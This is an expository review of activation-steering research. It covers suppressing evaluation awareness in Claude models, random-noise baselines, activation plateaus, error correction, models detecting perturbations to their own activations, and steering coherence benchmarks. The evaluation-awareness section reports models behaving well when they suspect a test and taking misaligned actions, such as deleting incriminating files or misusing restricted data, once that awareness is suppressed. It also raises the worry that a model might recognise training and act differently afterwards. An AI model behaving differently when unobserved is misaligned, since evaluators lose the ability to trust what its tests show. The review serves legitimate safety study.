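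1. They continued the model's pretraining on two sets of documents about it. One set said that the model writes type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. The other said that it can recognise a certain cue that always means it is being tested.
2. They used expert iteration to train the model to write type hints in evaluation settings. This method samples many answers, keeps those that show the wanted behaviour, and trains the model on them.

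The resulting model wrote type hints more often in evaluation contexts than in deployment contexts. Hua and colleagues then steered against evaluation awareness, and the model behaved during evaluation as it would during deployment. They made the steering vector from the original model, before either stage of training.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the developer's published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, applied the same idea to a commercial model with no deliberately installed difference. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted these vectors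 at every token position and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give a model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of cases that it might be in a test, and it never took the misaligned action. Subtracting any of the vectors made it say this less often. Subtracting some of them also led to misaligned actions, at rates of up to 8–9%, though most were between 0 and 5%.

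As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same norm as the ten selected features. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the selected ones did, and produced no misaligned actions. This is a stricter control than random directions, because an SAE feature is a direction that the model's activations actually use. But the four vectors from prompt pairs had different norms, so some of them may have changed the model's activations more than the random features did.

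The highest rate is unlikely to be an accident of picking the best of 14 vectors. If a vector's true rate were 1%, the chance of eight or more misaligned actions in 100 prompts would be about 1 in 100,000. The lower rates are less informative, because a rate of 1% is one prompt in 100, which isn't enough to distinguish a vector from a random feature.

Results varied across the datasets:

| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
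|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic takes these results as a good sign because the older Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. If evaluation awareness explained all of the improvement, suppressing it should have made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave about as often as Sonnet 4. This reasoning holds only if the steering suppressed most of the awareness. The researchers suspect that several dimensions of the activations represent it, so subtracting one vector may leave enough awareness to keep the model well behaved.

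They repeated the experiment in longer audits, in which another model sets up a scenario and interacts with Sonnet 4.5 over several turns. Suppressing some vectors again reduced mentions of testing and increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random SAE features. Most of the increase was passive compliance with harmful instructions. In one audit with the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model wrote that training a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" violated the data policy, then did it anyway. Suppression had evidently not removed its knowledge of the rule.

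A vector might also combine awareness of testing with a tendency to behave ethically, and subtracting it would then weaken both. Anthropic can't rule this out, but considers it less likely because the contrasting prompts contain nothing about good or bad conduct. The comparison with random features doesn't resolve the question, since those features are unlikely to contain the same mixture.

### Later Claude models

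Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments on later models, with mixed results. For Claude Opus 4.5, steering again reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. One of the type-hint researchers offers a possible explanation in a series of online notes headed *Overconfidence from early transformative AIs is a neglected, tractable, and existential problem*. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts that resembled honeypots, so the researcher guesses that Opus 4.5's good behaviour depended less on thinking it was being tested. But Anthropic steered Opus 4.5 only at a middle layer, and mentions of testing didn't fall to zero, so the steering may have been too weak.

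*Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased certain forms of misaligned behaviour in that model, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model showed the same pattern, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Its misalignment remained below that of the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The summary also describes a positive correlation between awareness and misalignment across six steering conditions. This is the reverse of the pattern in Sonnet 4.5, where less mention of testing was associated with more concerning behaviour, but six conditions are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Suppressing awareness increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than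 in earlier models.

Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that mentions of testing were significantly more common than in prior models, and that evaluation awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects". The newest models as of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are two versions of the same model. Their outputs expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than those of any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

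The Mythos 5.2 system card includes a measure of evaluation awareness that doesn't depend on what the model says. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal states connect recognition of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a model that recognises a test might become more careful, or might decide that a harmful request is harmless because nothing in the scenario is real.

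### Mention and influence

Most of the steering experiments above measure awareness by counting how often a model's output mentions being tested. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so steering might reduce the mentions while the recognition still affects the model's choices. The transcript would then look like ordinary use, and an evaluator would trust it too much.

A commenter on the type-hint researcher's notes points out that a vector that reduces mentions might act on the model's recognition of the test, its readiness to say controversial things, or its awareness of what influences its decisions. Any of these could bring mentions to zero. The researcher replies that mentions and recognition should fall together if the vector comes from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of a model talking about tests.

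In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained a probe on passages in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested. They then added or subtracted the probe's direction in 800 rows of the model's weight matrices. The table shows how often the reasoning mentioned a test on the paper's own prompts.

| Model | Awareness suppressed | Unmodified | Awareness increased |
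|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.8% | 17.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.2% | 22.9% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 27.9% |

On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, all three models stopped mentioning that they were being tested after suppression. Yet Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change on either dataset in how often the models carried out the harmful task. The counts can't show whether recognizing a test made no difference to these requests or the edit removed only the mentions. On a separate set of tool-use tasks, suppressing awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks with realistic details, so in that case the edit changed more than the wording. Increasing awareness raised the rate of compliance on obviously hypothetical tasks, which fits the idea that a model may comply because it thinks nothing is at stake.

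There is also some evidence that Sonnet 4.5 can be influenced by awareness of testing without mentioning it. In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and wrote nothing about a test. When the researchers subtracted a vector contrasting testing with conversation, the model deleted the files. Anthropic takes this to suggest that unmentioned awareness had contributed to the refusal, but notes that the steering may just have degraded the model's reasoning. The researchers also sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from an earlier snapshot of the model, without steering. Among the responses that didn't mention testing, the activity of four awareness-related features predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

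The type-hint experiment is a more direct test, because it measures a behaviour that doesn't involve talking about tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports that the steered model acted as if deployed even when the evaluation cue was present. If steering had only stopped the model from mentioning evaluation, the type hints should have remained in the code. Hua and colleagues also made the vector before training the model to connect tests with type hints, so it can't contain a link that only that training created.

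The vector could still reduce type hints if the original model already associated test questions with carefully annotated code, because it might then make type hints rarer in any program. One way to check is to add the same vector to coding prompts that contain no sign of a test. If type hints became equally rare there, the vector would be acting on coding style.

The result is also easier to obtain than it would be for an ordinary model, because the training documents explicitly link evaluation to type hints and a single cue marks every test. A commercial model may recognise tests from many small signs, and this may affect its choices in ways that no document describes. Steering can give the model another sign that it is being tested, since models can sometimes detect changes to their activations, including changes made with random vectors.

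## Random noise in activations

Researchers use "noise" to mean several different changes to activations, which differ mainly in how closely they resemble a steering vector or the model's real activations. A steering vector may have more effect than one kind of noise and less than another.

| Noise | Recipe | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random vector | Draw one vector with all directions equally likely, scale it, and add it at every token | The norm of a steering vector and its constancy across tokens |
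| Fresh Gaussian noise | Draw new random numbers for each token | The typical size of the push, but no lasting direction |
| Dropout | Set random entries of the activation to zero and scale up the rest | The average value of each entry |
| Covariance-matched noise | Draw from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations | How much activations vary in each direction |
| Averaged random difference | Subtract unrelated real activations in pairs and average the results | Roughly the same spread, and the recipe for a difference in means |

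Developers have long used dropout in training to stop networks from relying too much on single entries. At a dropout rate *r*, each entry becomes zero with probability *r*, and the surviving entries are multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5, the activation (2, 3, 6) might become (4, 0, 12). The average over many draws is the original activation. Gaussian noise averages out too, but it changes every entry by a similar amount, whereas dropout changes large entries most and barely changes entries near zero. The typical norm of the change is √(*r*/(1 − *r*)) times the norm of the activation, which is a third of the activation's norm at *r* = 0.1 and equal to it at *r* = 0.5.

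The covariance of a set of activations records how much each entry varies and which entries rise and fall together. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, while isotropic noise has the same variance in every direction. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along each of the others, a covariance-matched draw will typically be ten times as long along that axis as along any other. An isotropic draw will on average be equally long along all of them. Matching the covariance still misses much of the structure in real activations. For example, if they form two separate clusters, many of the matched draws will fall in the empty space between them.

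*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) uses the averaged random difference as its strictest control. This is the average of the differences within 30 random pairs of activations from ordinary web text. A difference in means is computed the same way, except that its pairs differ in a chosen concept. The control is a little weaker than it looks, because an average of many random differences is close to Gaussian however the individual activations are distributed. It should therefore behave much like covariance-matched noise and, like that noise, it loses the clusters found in real activations.

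### The GPT-2-XL test of 2023

Turner and colleagues ran one of the early random vector controls, on GPT-2-XL. They drew Gaussian noise for each position that their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector changed at layer 20, and scaled it to the vector's norm at that position. With a coefficient of c = 1, the noise changed the completions little. The prompt "I think you're" continued with "right. I'm just not sure how to" both with and without the noise, and both completions then turned to programming.

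The random vector had little effect even though it was about as long as the activation, which is enough to turn the activation by about 45°. But it changed only two token positions, because the start-of-text marker was the same in both contrast prompts and the difference there was zero. Later layers could still use the rest of the prompt unchanged, which probably explains some of the robustness.

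The team matched the random vector to the anger vector at c = 10, which turns an activation by about 84°. The completions visibly changed but remained about as coherent as unsteered text. Turner and colleagues concluded that GPT-2-XL resists random disturbance and responds to consistent feature directions.

Turner and colleagues also ran dozens of prompts through the anger-steered, randomly steered and unmodified models and measured the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities. The anger vector changed the probabilities less than the random vector did. They took this as a sign that the anger vector is more targeted. That is plausible, but it means the total change in the output is a poor measure of whether a vector carries a concept. A comparison with noise also has to include which tokens became more likely. Random vectors can even weaken a model's trained refusals, so a change in behaviour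 that people care about isn't enough to show that a vector carries a concept either.

A vector made from meaningless text disrupted generation, although an isotropic random vector of similar norm had done almost nothing. The team made the text vector by subtracting the activations for spaces from those for the string "fdsajl; fs", then rescaling the result to roughly the norm of the weak anger vector. It probably had more effect because it comes from activations the model really computes, so it lies along directions that later layers use. The team tested only one model and read its completions informally, but later researchers met the same problem when choosing a fair baseline.

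### Activation plateaus

When researchers push an activation further and further in one direction, later activations barely change at first and then change sharply. The initial range with little change is called an activation plateau.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured plateaus in GPT-2-small with a method Heimersheim and Mendel introduced earlier that year. They took the activation at the last token of a ten-token prompt, just before layer 1, where activations have a norm of about 56. They moved it towards a target in 100 steps of length 0.5 and recorded how far the final-layer activation shifted after each step. They repeated this for 1,000 prompts and two kinds of target.

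When the target was another real activation, the output changed fastest at step 41 on average, after a push of about 21. With a covariance-matched random point as the target, it changed fastest at step 52, after a push of about 26. The targets were typically about 40 away, so the fastest change on the way to a real activation came roughly halfway there.

Giglemiani and colleagues then varied the starting point, always pushing towards a random target. The plateaus were flattest around real activations and weaker around covariance-matched random points and synthetic activations assembled from SAE features. The model therefore seems to be robust specifically around activations that it would compute itself. If later layers were insensitive to all small changes, the starting point wouldn't have mattered.

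One explanation is that plateaus are a form of error correction. In the pentagon of five concepts from the first section, an active concept adds 0.31 to the reading of its neighbour even when the neighbour is absent. A later layer could remove this interference by subtracting a threshold of, say, 0.5 and setting negative results to zero. A reading of 0.31 would become 0, while a reading of 1 from an active concept would become 0.5. This would also filter out small random pushes, which typically change each reading only slightly.

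Because of plateaus, the norm of the added vector matters in any comparison with noise. On the plateau, a concept vector and a random vector may both have almost no effect, so a test at one small norm could miss a difference that appears at a larger one.

### The dispute over fair baselines

Heimersheim and Mendel had also found that pushes towards real activations took effect sooner than pushes towards covariance-matched random points. This seemed to support the idea that models are more sensitive along directions they use. But Heimersheim later co-wrote a criticism of that comparison. In Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, the objection is that a push from the original activation x towards a target y also removes x. After a fraction *t* of the distance, the activation is

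(1 − *t*) x + *t* y

Halfway from an activation x to a random vector, only half of x is left. A steering vector or an SAE feature adds something to x without necessarily removing any of it, so noise that also removes part of x will look unusually powerful in comparison.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore proposed a baseline that does not use the current activation, x. They drew two covariance-matched random points and used the difference between them as the direction. They did the same with pairs of real activations. They moved activations at layer 6 of GPT-2-small along each kind of direction by lengths of up to 101, over about 2 million tokens. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

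Directions that subtracted the original activation changed the next-token probabilities more than those that didn't, for both real and random points. When the original wasn't subtracted, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between covariance-matched points. Lee and Heimersheim infer that subtracting the original probably influenced the earlier result. That can't be the whole explanation, because both of the earlier directions subtracted it. Perhaps moving toward a real activation replaces the original with something meaningful for the model to process, while moving toward a random point doesn't, but the experiment doesn't test this.

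The results for SAE features also depended on the baseline. All the kinds of SAE feature tested had more effect on average than isotropic noise of the same norm. Compared with covariance-matched differences, which resemble typical differences between two unrelated activations, some had more effect and others less, depending on the autoencoder's training method and how many features it typically used at once. Features from sparser autoencoders, which use fewer at a time, had larger effects.

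Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than an isotropic perturbation of the same length, and called the reconstruction errors pathological. With the same corrected baselines, most of this excess disappeared at layer 6, though results varied at other layers. Lee and Heimersheim caution that they compared averages, and that individual curves showed the pattern less clearly.

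### Testing for feature-specific error correction

If plateaus come from error correction, they should be shorter for a push along one feature than for a push spread over several. This is because a network that computes with more features than it has dimensions has to suppress interference while still responding to genuine features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction, and they published a test of it in June 2026.

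Their main experiments use Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google:

1. Record the activation a at the last token of a five-token piece of web text, at layer 2.
2. Rotate it by an angle α towards a chosen direction, keeping its norm fixed.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved.
4. Repeat for 30 texts, take the median distance at each angle, and find the smallest angle at which it crosses a threshold.

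The result of the last step is the plateau-breaking angle. The rotation is

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

where u is a vector of norm 1 along the part of the chosen direction that is perpendicular to a. For example, rotating (10, 0) by 30° towards (0, 1) gives (8.66, 5), which still has norm 10. Fixing the norm means that a difference between two directions can't come from one of them lengthening the activation more.

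Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take pairs of directions, make them perpendicular, and measure the plateau-breaking angle for each direction alone and for mixtures of the two. They set the threshold for each pair at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses, so that both directions are certain to reach it. They first tried a single threshold for all pairs but dropped it because directions differed too much in sensitivity, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure.

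One of their examples combines wealth and gender. For each concept, they computed a contrastive direction as the difference in mean activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". With the prompt "The other day I met someone who", a 30° rotation towards poverty produced a man with no money for food, and a 20° rotation towards femininity produced a woman wearing earrings. A 30° rotation towards an even mixture of the two directions produced a homeless woman, so the mixture combined both concepts meaningfully.

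Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the two plateau-breaking angles, and let s be the sine of the angle for a mixture cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂. They fit the equation

(s cos φ / s₁)*ᵖ* + (s sin φ / s₂)*ᵖ* = 1

and the exponent *p* shows how the model treats mixtures. If *p* = 2 and the two directions are equally sensitive, every mixture breaks the plateau at the same angle as the pure directions. The model then responds only to the overall size of the push. If *p* is above 2, a mixture has to go further. At the extreme, where *p* is infinite, the plateau breaks only when the push along one of the directions is large enough by itself.

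With *p* = 2, the model's sensitivity to any push depends on a sum of squares along at most *d* perpendicular axes, where *d* is the dimension of the residual stream. The model can therefore single out at most *d* feature directions. Superposition requires it to single out many more, and an exponent above 2 removes this limit.

The table gives the average exponent for each kind of direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) directions are the perpendicular axes along which activations vary most. The last column, calculated from the equation, shows how much further an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must go than either direction alone.

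| Direction | Mean *p* | 95% interval | Median *p* | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE feature | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Averaged random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

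The effect is small. For an even mixture, both cosines equal 1/√2, and the equation gives

s / s₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*)

At *p* = 2.42 this ratio is 1.06, so if each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30°, the even mixture breaks it at about 32°. With an infinite exponent, the ratio would be √2, or 41% further, and the angle would be 45°. The median exponent for contrastive directions is 2.30, which corresponds to an extra push of only 4.6%. It is lower than the mean because some pairs have high exponents. The evidence for MELBO vectors is weaker than for the other two, since their interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps those of all three controls.

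The exponent compares two directions with mixtures of the two, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction, so the 6% does not measure a concept direction's advantage over noise. A random direction can have an exponent of 2 and still need a much larger push than a concept direction. In the wealth and gender example, both concept directions moved the later activations more than a typical isotropic vector did at the same angle.

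The random controls are also a weaker test than they seem. An even mixture of two isotropic random vectors is another isotropic random vector, so on average it should break the plateau at the same angle as the originals, whether or not the model corrects errors. Averaged random differences should behave similarly, because they are close to Gaussian. These controls do show that the fitting procedure doesn't produce exponents above 2 by itself. The PCA result is more informative, because a mixture of two PCA directions isn't another PCA direction, so the construction doesn't force the exponent to be 2.

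### How far the result holds

The result for contrastive directions held in every variation that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried. They tested five more models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, other layers, other thresholds, Chinese text and computer code, and also tried adding the vector instead of rotating towards it. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, the mean exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

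They also applied the method to a toy network whose true features they knew. It had 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features, and it removed noise from inputs in which two features were active. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features, and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 with them. In one version of the network, the plateau ended at a push of about 4.2 along single features, 4.7 along an even mixture and 5.9 along random directions.

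This suggests that 2.42 may be too low for the language models' real features, since a contrastive direction probably matches them only roughly. But the toy network has two layers, an unusual activation function and mostly untrained weights, so its numbers aren't a guide to the size of the true exponent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attach little importance to the specific values.

They offer two other explanations for the findings. Plateaus may come from a general robustness that models learn in training, where broad regions of activation space lead to similar outputs, rather than from correcting interference. This would leave the preference for some directions over their mixtures unexplained. Alternatively, real activations may lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and later layers may pull slightly disturbed activations back towards it. The model would then correct errors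 without having fixed feature directions. The finding that plateaus are flatter around real activations than around random points fits this account at least as well as the one based on features.

A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. A preliminary search for directions with the highest exponent found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Models that locate noise in their own activations

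Noise in a model's activations can be detectable even when it doesn't change the model's answers. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters could tell when their activations had been perturbed. They showed each model two sentences and perturbed the activations for only one. At every token of that sentence and every layer, they applied either dropout or fresh Gaussian noise to the outputs of the attention and MLP modules. Then they asked the model which sentence had been perturbed.

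With no disturbance, the models answered with chance accuracy or declined to choose. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight answered correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. Three tokens of disturbed text were enough for most models to reach 90%.

A model might achieve this without recognising anything, if noise draws it towards the disturbed sentence. To check, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed one of two sentences in the same way and asked the model an easy question about them, such as which one was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. Every model had a range of noise levels at which it began to locate the disturbance and still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly.

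| Model | Dropout rate | Gaussian standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.10–0.52 | 0.001–0.004 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06–0.46 | 0.003–0.010 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.14–0.68 | 0.006–0.014 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18–0.54 | 0.10–0.22 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.36–0.86 | 0.14–0.27 |

Each range runs from the strongest disturbance that had no effect on the model's guesses to the strongest at which it still answered the easy questions reliably. The noise range for Seed-OSS-36B starts at 0.14, which is 35 times the top of the range for Mistral-Small-24B. The dropout ranges are much closer together, probably because dropout automatically adjusts for differences in the scale of the models' activations and a fixed standard deviation doesn't. At a dropout rate of 0.46, the top of the range for Llama3.1-8B, the typical disturbance is 92% as large as the module output.

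For most models, the disturbance made the second of the two sentences more probable, so the models' success doesn't seem to come from the disturbed sentence looking less probable. The later layers don't simply remove the noise either. When Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed only the first third of the layers, accuracy was slightly higher than when they disturbed all of them. This result is compatible with the plateau experiments, which changed a single position at one layer, but it shows that error correction has limits.

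Detecting noise in a single sentence, without another for comparison, was harder. Without noise, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings, most models reported one in at least 66% of cases with dropout and 96% with Gaussian noise. Control questions ruled out a general increase in "yes" answers. Olmo3.1-32B rarely reported a disturbance, even though it could locate one accurately. A late stage of its training had made it answer "no" more often to any question without a clear answer.

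Naming the type of disturbance was harder still. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved on both types as the disturbance grew stronger. Qwen3-32B still strongly preferred the answer "dropout", and at the highest level it correctly named Gaussian noise only 14.5% of the time. When the options were "masking" and "jitter" instead, it identified the noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 control pairs of labels, such as "X" and "Y", produced the same pattern. Most of the other models learned to tell the two types apart from a few labelled examples in the prompt.

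It isn't surprising that the activations contain the information needed to distinguish dropout from Gaussian noise, since a simple probe could probably do it. Fornasiere and colleagues find it harder to explain how two models connected that information to the right words, since the models' technical reports don't mention either kind of disturbance in training. They worry that a model trained with dropout could learn to use the dropout to recognise training, and behave differently once training ends.

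## How steering and random vectors affect coherence

Moving a model's activations or weights far enough in almost any direction will ruin its output, so a study that claims steering worked also has to report the quality of the text. Studies usually call this quality coherence, but the term covers several properties, and a text can lose one while keeping the rest.

### Fluency, relevance, consistency and ability

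Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt while a researcher steers the model towards weddings. Each of these invented answers has a different fault:

| Answer | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Blot it, sprinkle bride salt, rinse the the cold." | Relevant, but not fluent |
| "A wedding is a day that two families always remember." | Fluent, but irrelevant |
| "Rinse it in cold water now. Never let cold water touch it." | Fluent and relevant, but inconsistent |
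| "Put it in a hot dryer, which lifts the stain." | Coherent, but wrong |

The last answer is coherent but wrong, since heat tends to set a stain. Steering can also reduce a model's ability in this way, and a reader who doesn't know about stains won't notice the error.

Researchers measure fluency with a judge, a second language model that scores the text against written criteria, or with perplexity under the unsteered model. Perplexity is misleadingly low when the text repeats itself. If a 50-token answer starts with five tokens of probability 0.05 and then repeats them in a loop at probability 0.9 each, its perplexity is only about 1.5, far lower than that of ordinary prose. Perplexity is also high for a fluent sentence about weddings if the prompt gave no reason to expect one.

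Measuring relevance requires a judge, and a strict judge may treat the steered concept itself as a digression. Studies also differ on whether coherence includes relevance. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) has the judge score the two separately. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) includes relevance in its coherence criteria, so an off-topic answer gets a low score even if it reads well. Coherence scores from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

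Researchers usually measure consistency over a long answer by counting repetition. Herbster and colleagues count how many four-token sequences recur and how many sentences closely resemble one from an earlier turn. Neither count detects contradictions, and both rise in any long conversation, so researchers need an unsteered conversation for comparison. Many steering experiments can't test consistency over a long answer because they generate only 32 or 128 tokens.

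Retained ability is a score on an unrelated test, such as the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Each question needs only a one-letter answer, so a model could in principle pass and still be unable to write a paragraph.

### AxBench and its harmonic mean

In the most widely used steering benchmark, AxBench, a judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, combine the three scores with a harmonic mean:

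overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

As any score approaches 0, its reciprocal grows without limit and the overall score falls to 0.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

The fourth row could be a fluent answer about weddings that ignores the question. The fifth could be an excellent answer from a model that steering didn't affect. Both get an overall score of 0, so that score doesn't show whether the steering was too strong or too weak.

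Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, taken from SAE feature labels, on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that worked best on five instructions, and scored it on five others. The table shows averages over the four layers. The detection column gives the probability that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

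| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (trained change to weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly steered best, though its lead depended on the model. On the smaller model at layer 10, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored at most 0.63. The probe detected concepts about as well as any other method but was nearly useless for steering, which is further evidence that the best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for steering toward it.

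Answers steered with a difference in means have an average overall score of 0.239. Because the ratings are whole numbers, the lowest overall score above 0 is 1, so at least 76% of these answers scored 0. For answers steered with SAE features, the figure is at least 83%.

The design favoured prompting in two ways. Another language model wrote each prompt and was told to make the answer mention the concept even where it seemed out of place, which is close to what the judge rewarded. The prompt also used the concept's label directly, whereas an SAE feature can score well only if its label is right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAE result.

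The comparison didn't include a random vector, so it isn't clear what score would indicate no effect. The first principal component, which isn't chosen to separate positive examples from negative ones, did slightly better than the probe. Scores around 0.1 may therefore have little to do with the concept.

### Later results on AxBench

Several papers from 2026 report much higher scores. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains activation steering to imitate the effect of a prompt. This method beat prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma models because its answers contained more of the concept. On the smaller model, relevance to the instruction dropped noticeably.

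*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a shift adapter, a learned shift in activations, for each of the 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. The adapters scored 0.867, against 0.914 for LoRA. Wu and colleagues had measured only about 0.64 for LoRA on the same model, so how researchers train and tune a method can matter as much as which method they choose. Both new scores are higher than the original prompting results on that model, although the experiments were separate.

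*Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its full title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. The paper chooses among 20 steering strengths for each feature, while prompting has no strength to choose. Picking the best of 20 noisy scores inflates the result by chance unless the final score comes from fresh answers. Wu and colleagues split their instructions in two for this reason.

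Text can also be mediocre despite a high overall score. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored its AxBench results, counting only concepts whose average fluency and instruction ratings cleared a minimum for every method and model. The ranking of the methods didn't change, but no concept cleared a minimum above 1.7 out of 2. Raising the minimum to 1.5 increased one method's measured gain over the unsteered model from 96% to 119%, but only because it excluded concepts that the method handled badly.

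### From no effect to gibberish

As the steering coefficient rises, the output usually goes through three stages. At first it barely changes, as expected from the activation plateaus in the previous section. The coefficient then reaches a usable range, where the concept appears and the text stays readable. Above that range, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent.

For every method on AxBench, relevance to the instruction fell steadily as steering strength increased. The concept score mostly kept rising at the later layers, but at the earlier ones it rose and then fell, perhaps because the text became too garbled to express anything. Bas and Novak found the same rise and fall for most of their 50 behaviours, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. A few formatting behaviours instead benefited from stronger steering.

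The range of steering strengths that keeps answers coherent can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-in-means vectors at 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and counted the answers that scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence. All 313 passed at strength 1, 63 passed at strength 3, and 4 passed at strength 5. According to the paper, this doesn't establish a best strength for other settings or a sudden transition. Steering at a single layer would probably allow higher strengths, because the added vectors wouldn't accumulate across layers.

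In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) steered Gemma-2-2B towards London from the prompt "I think", at scales below and above the limit for coherent text. At scale 100, the best setting, the model wrote plausible sentences about a portrait gallery and a family home in north London. At scale 160, it ran words together and wrote almost entirely about designers and exhibitions, including a London show that celebrated Parisian fashion. A judge that checked only for London would still have passed this text because it mentioned the city.

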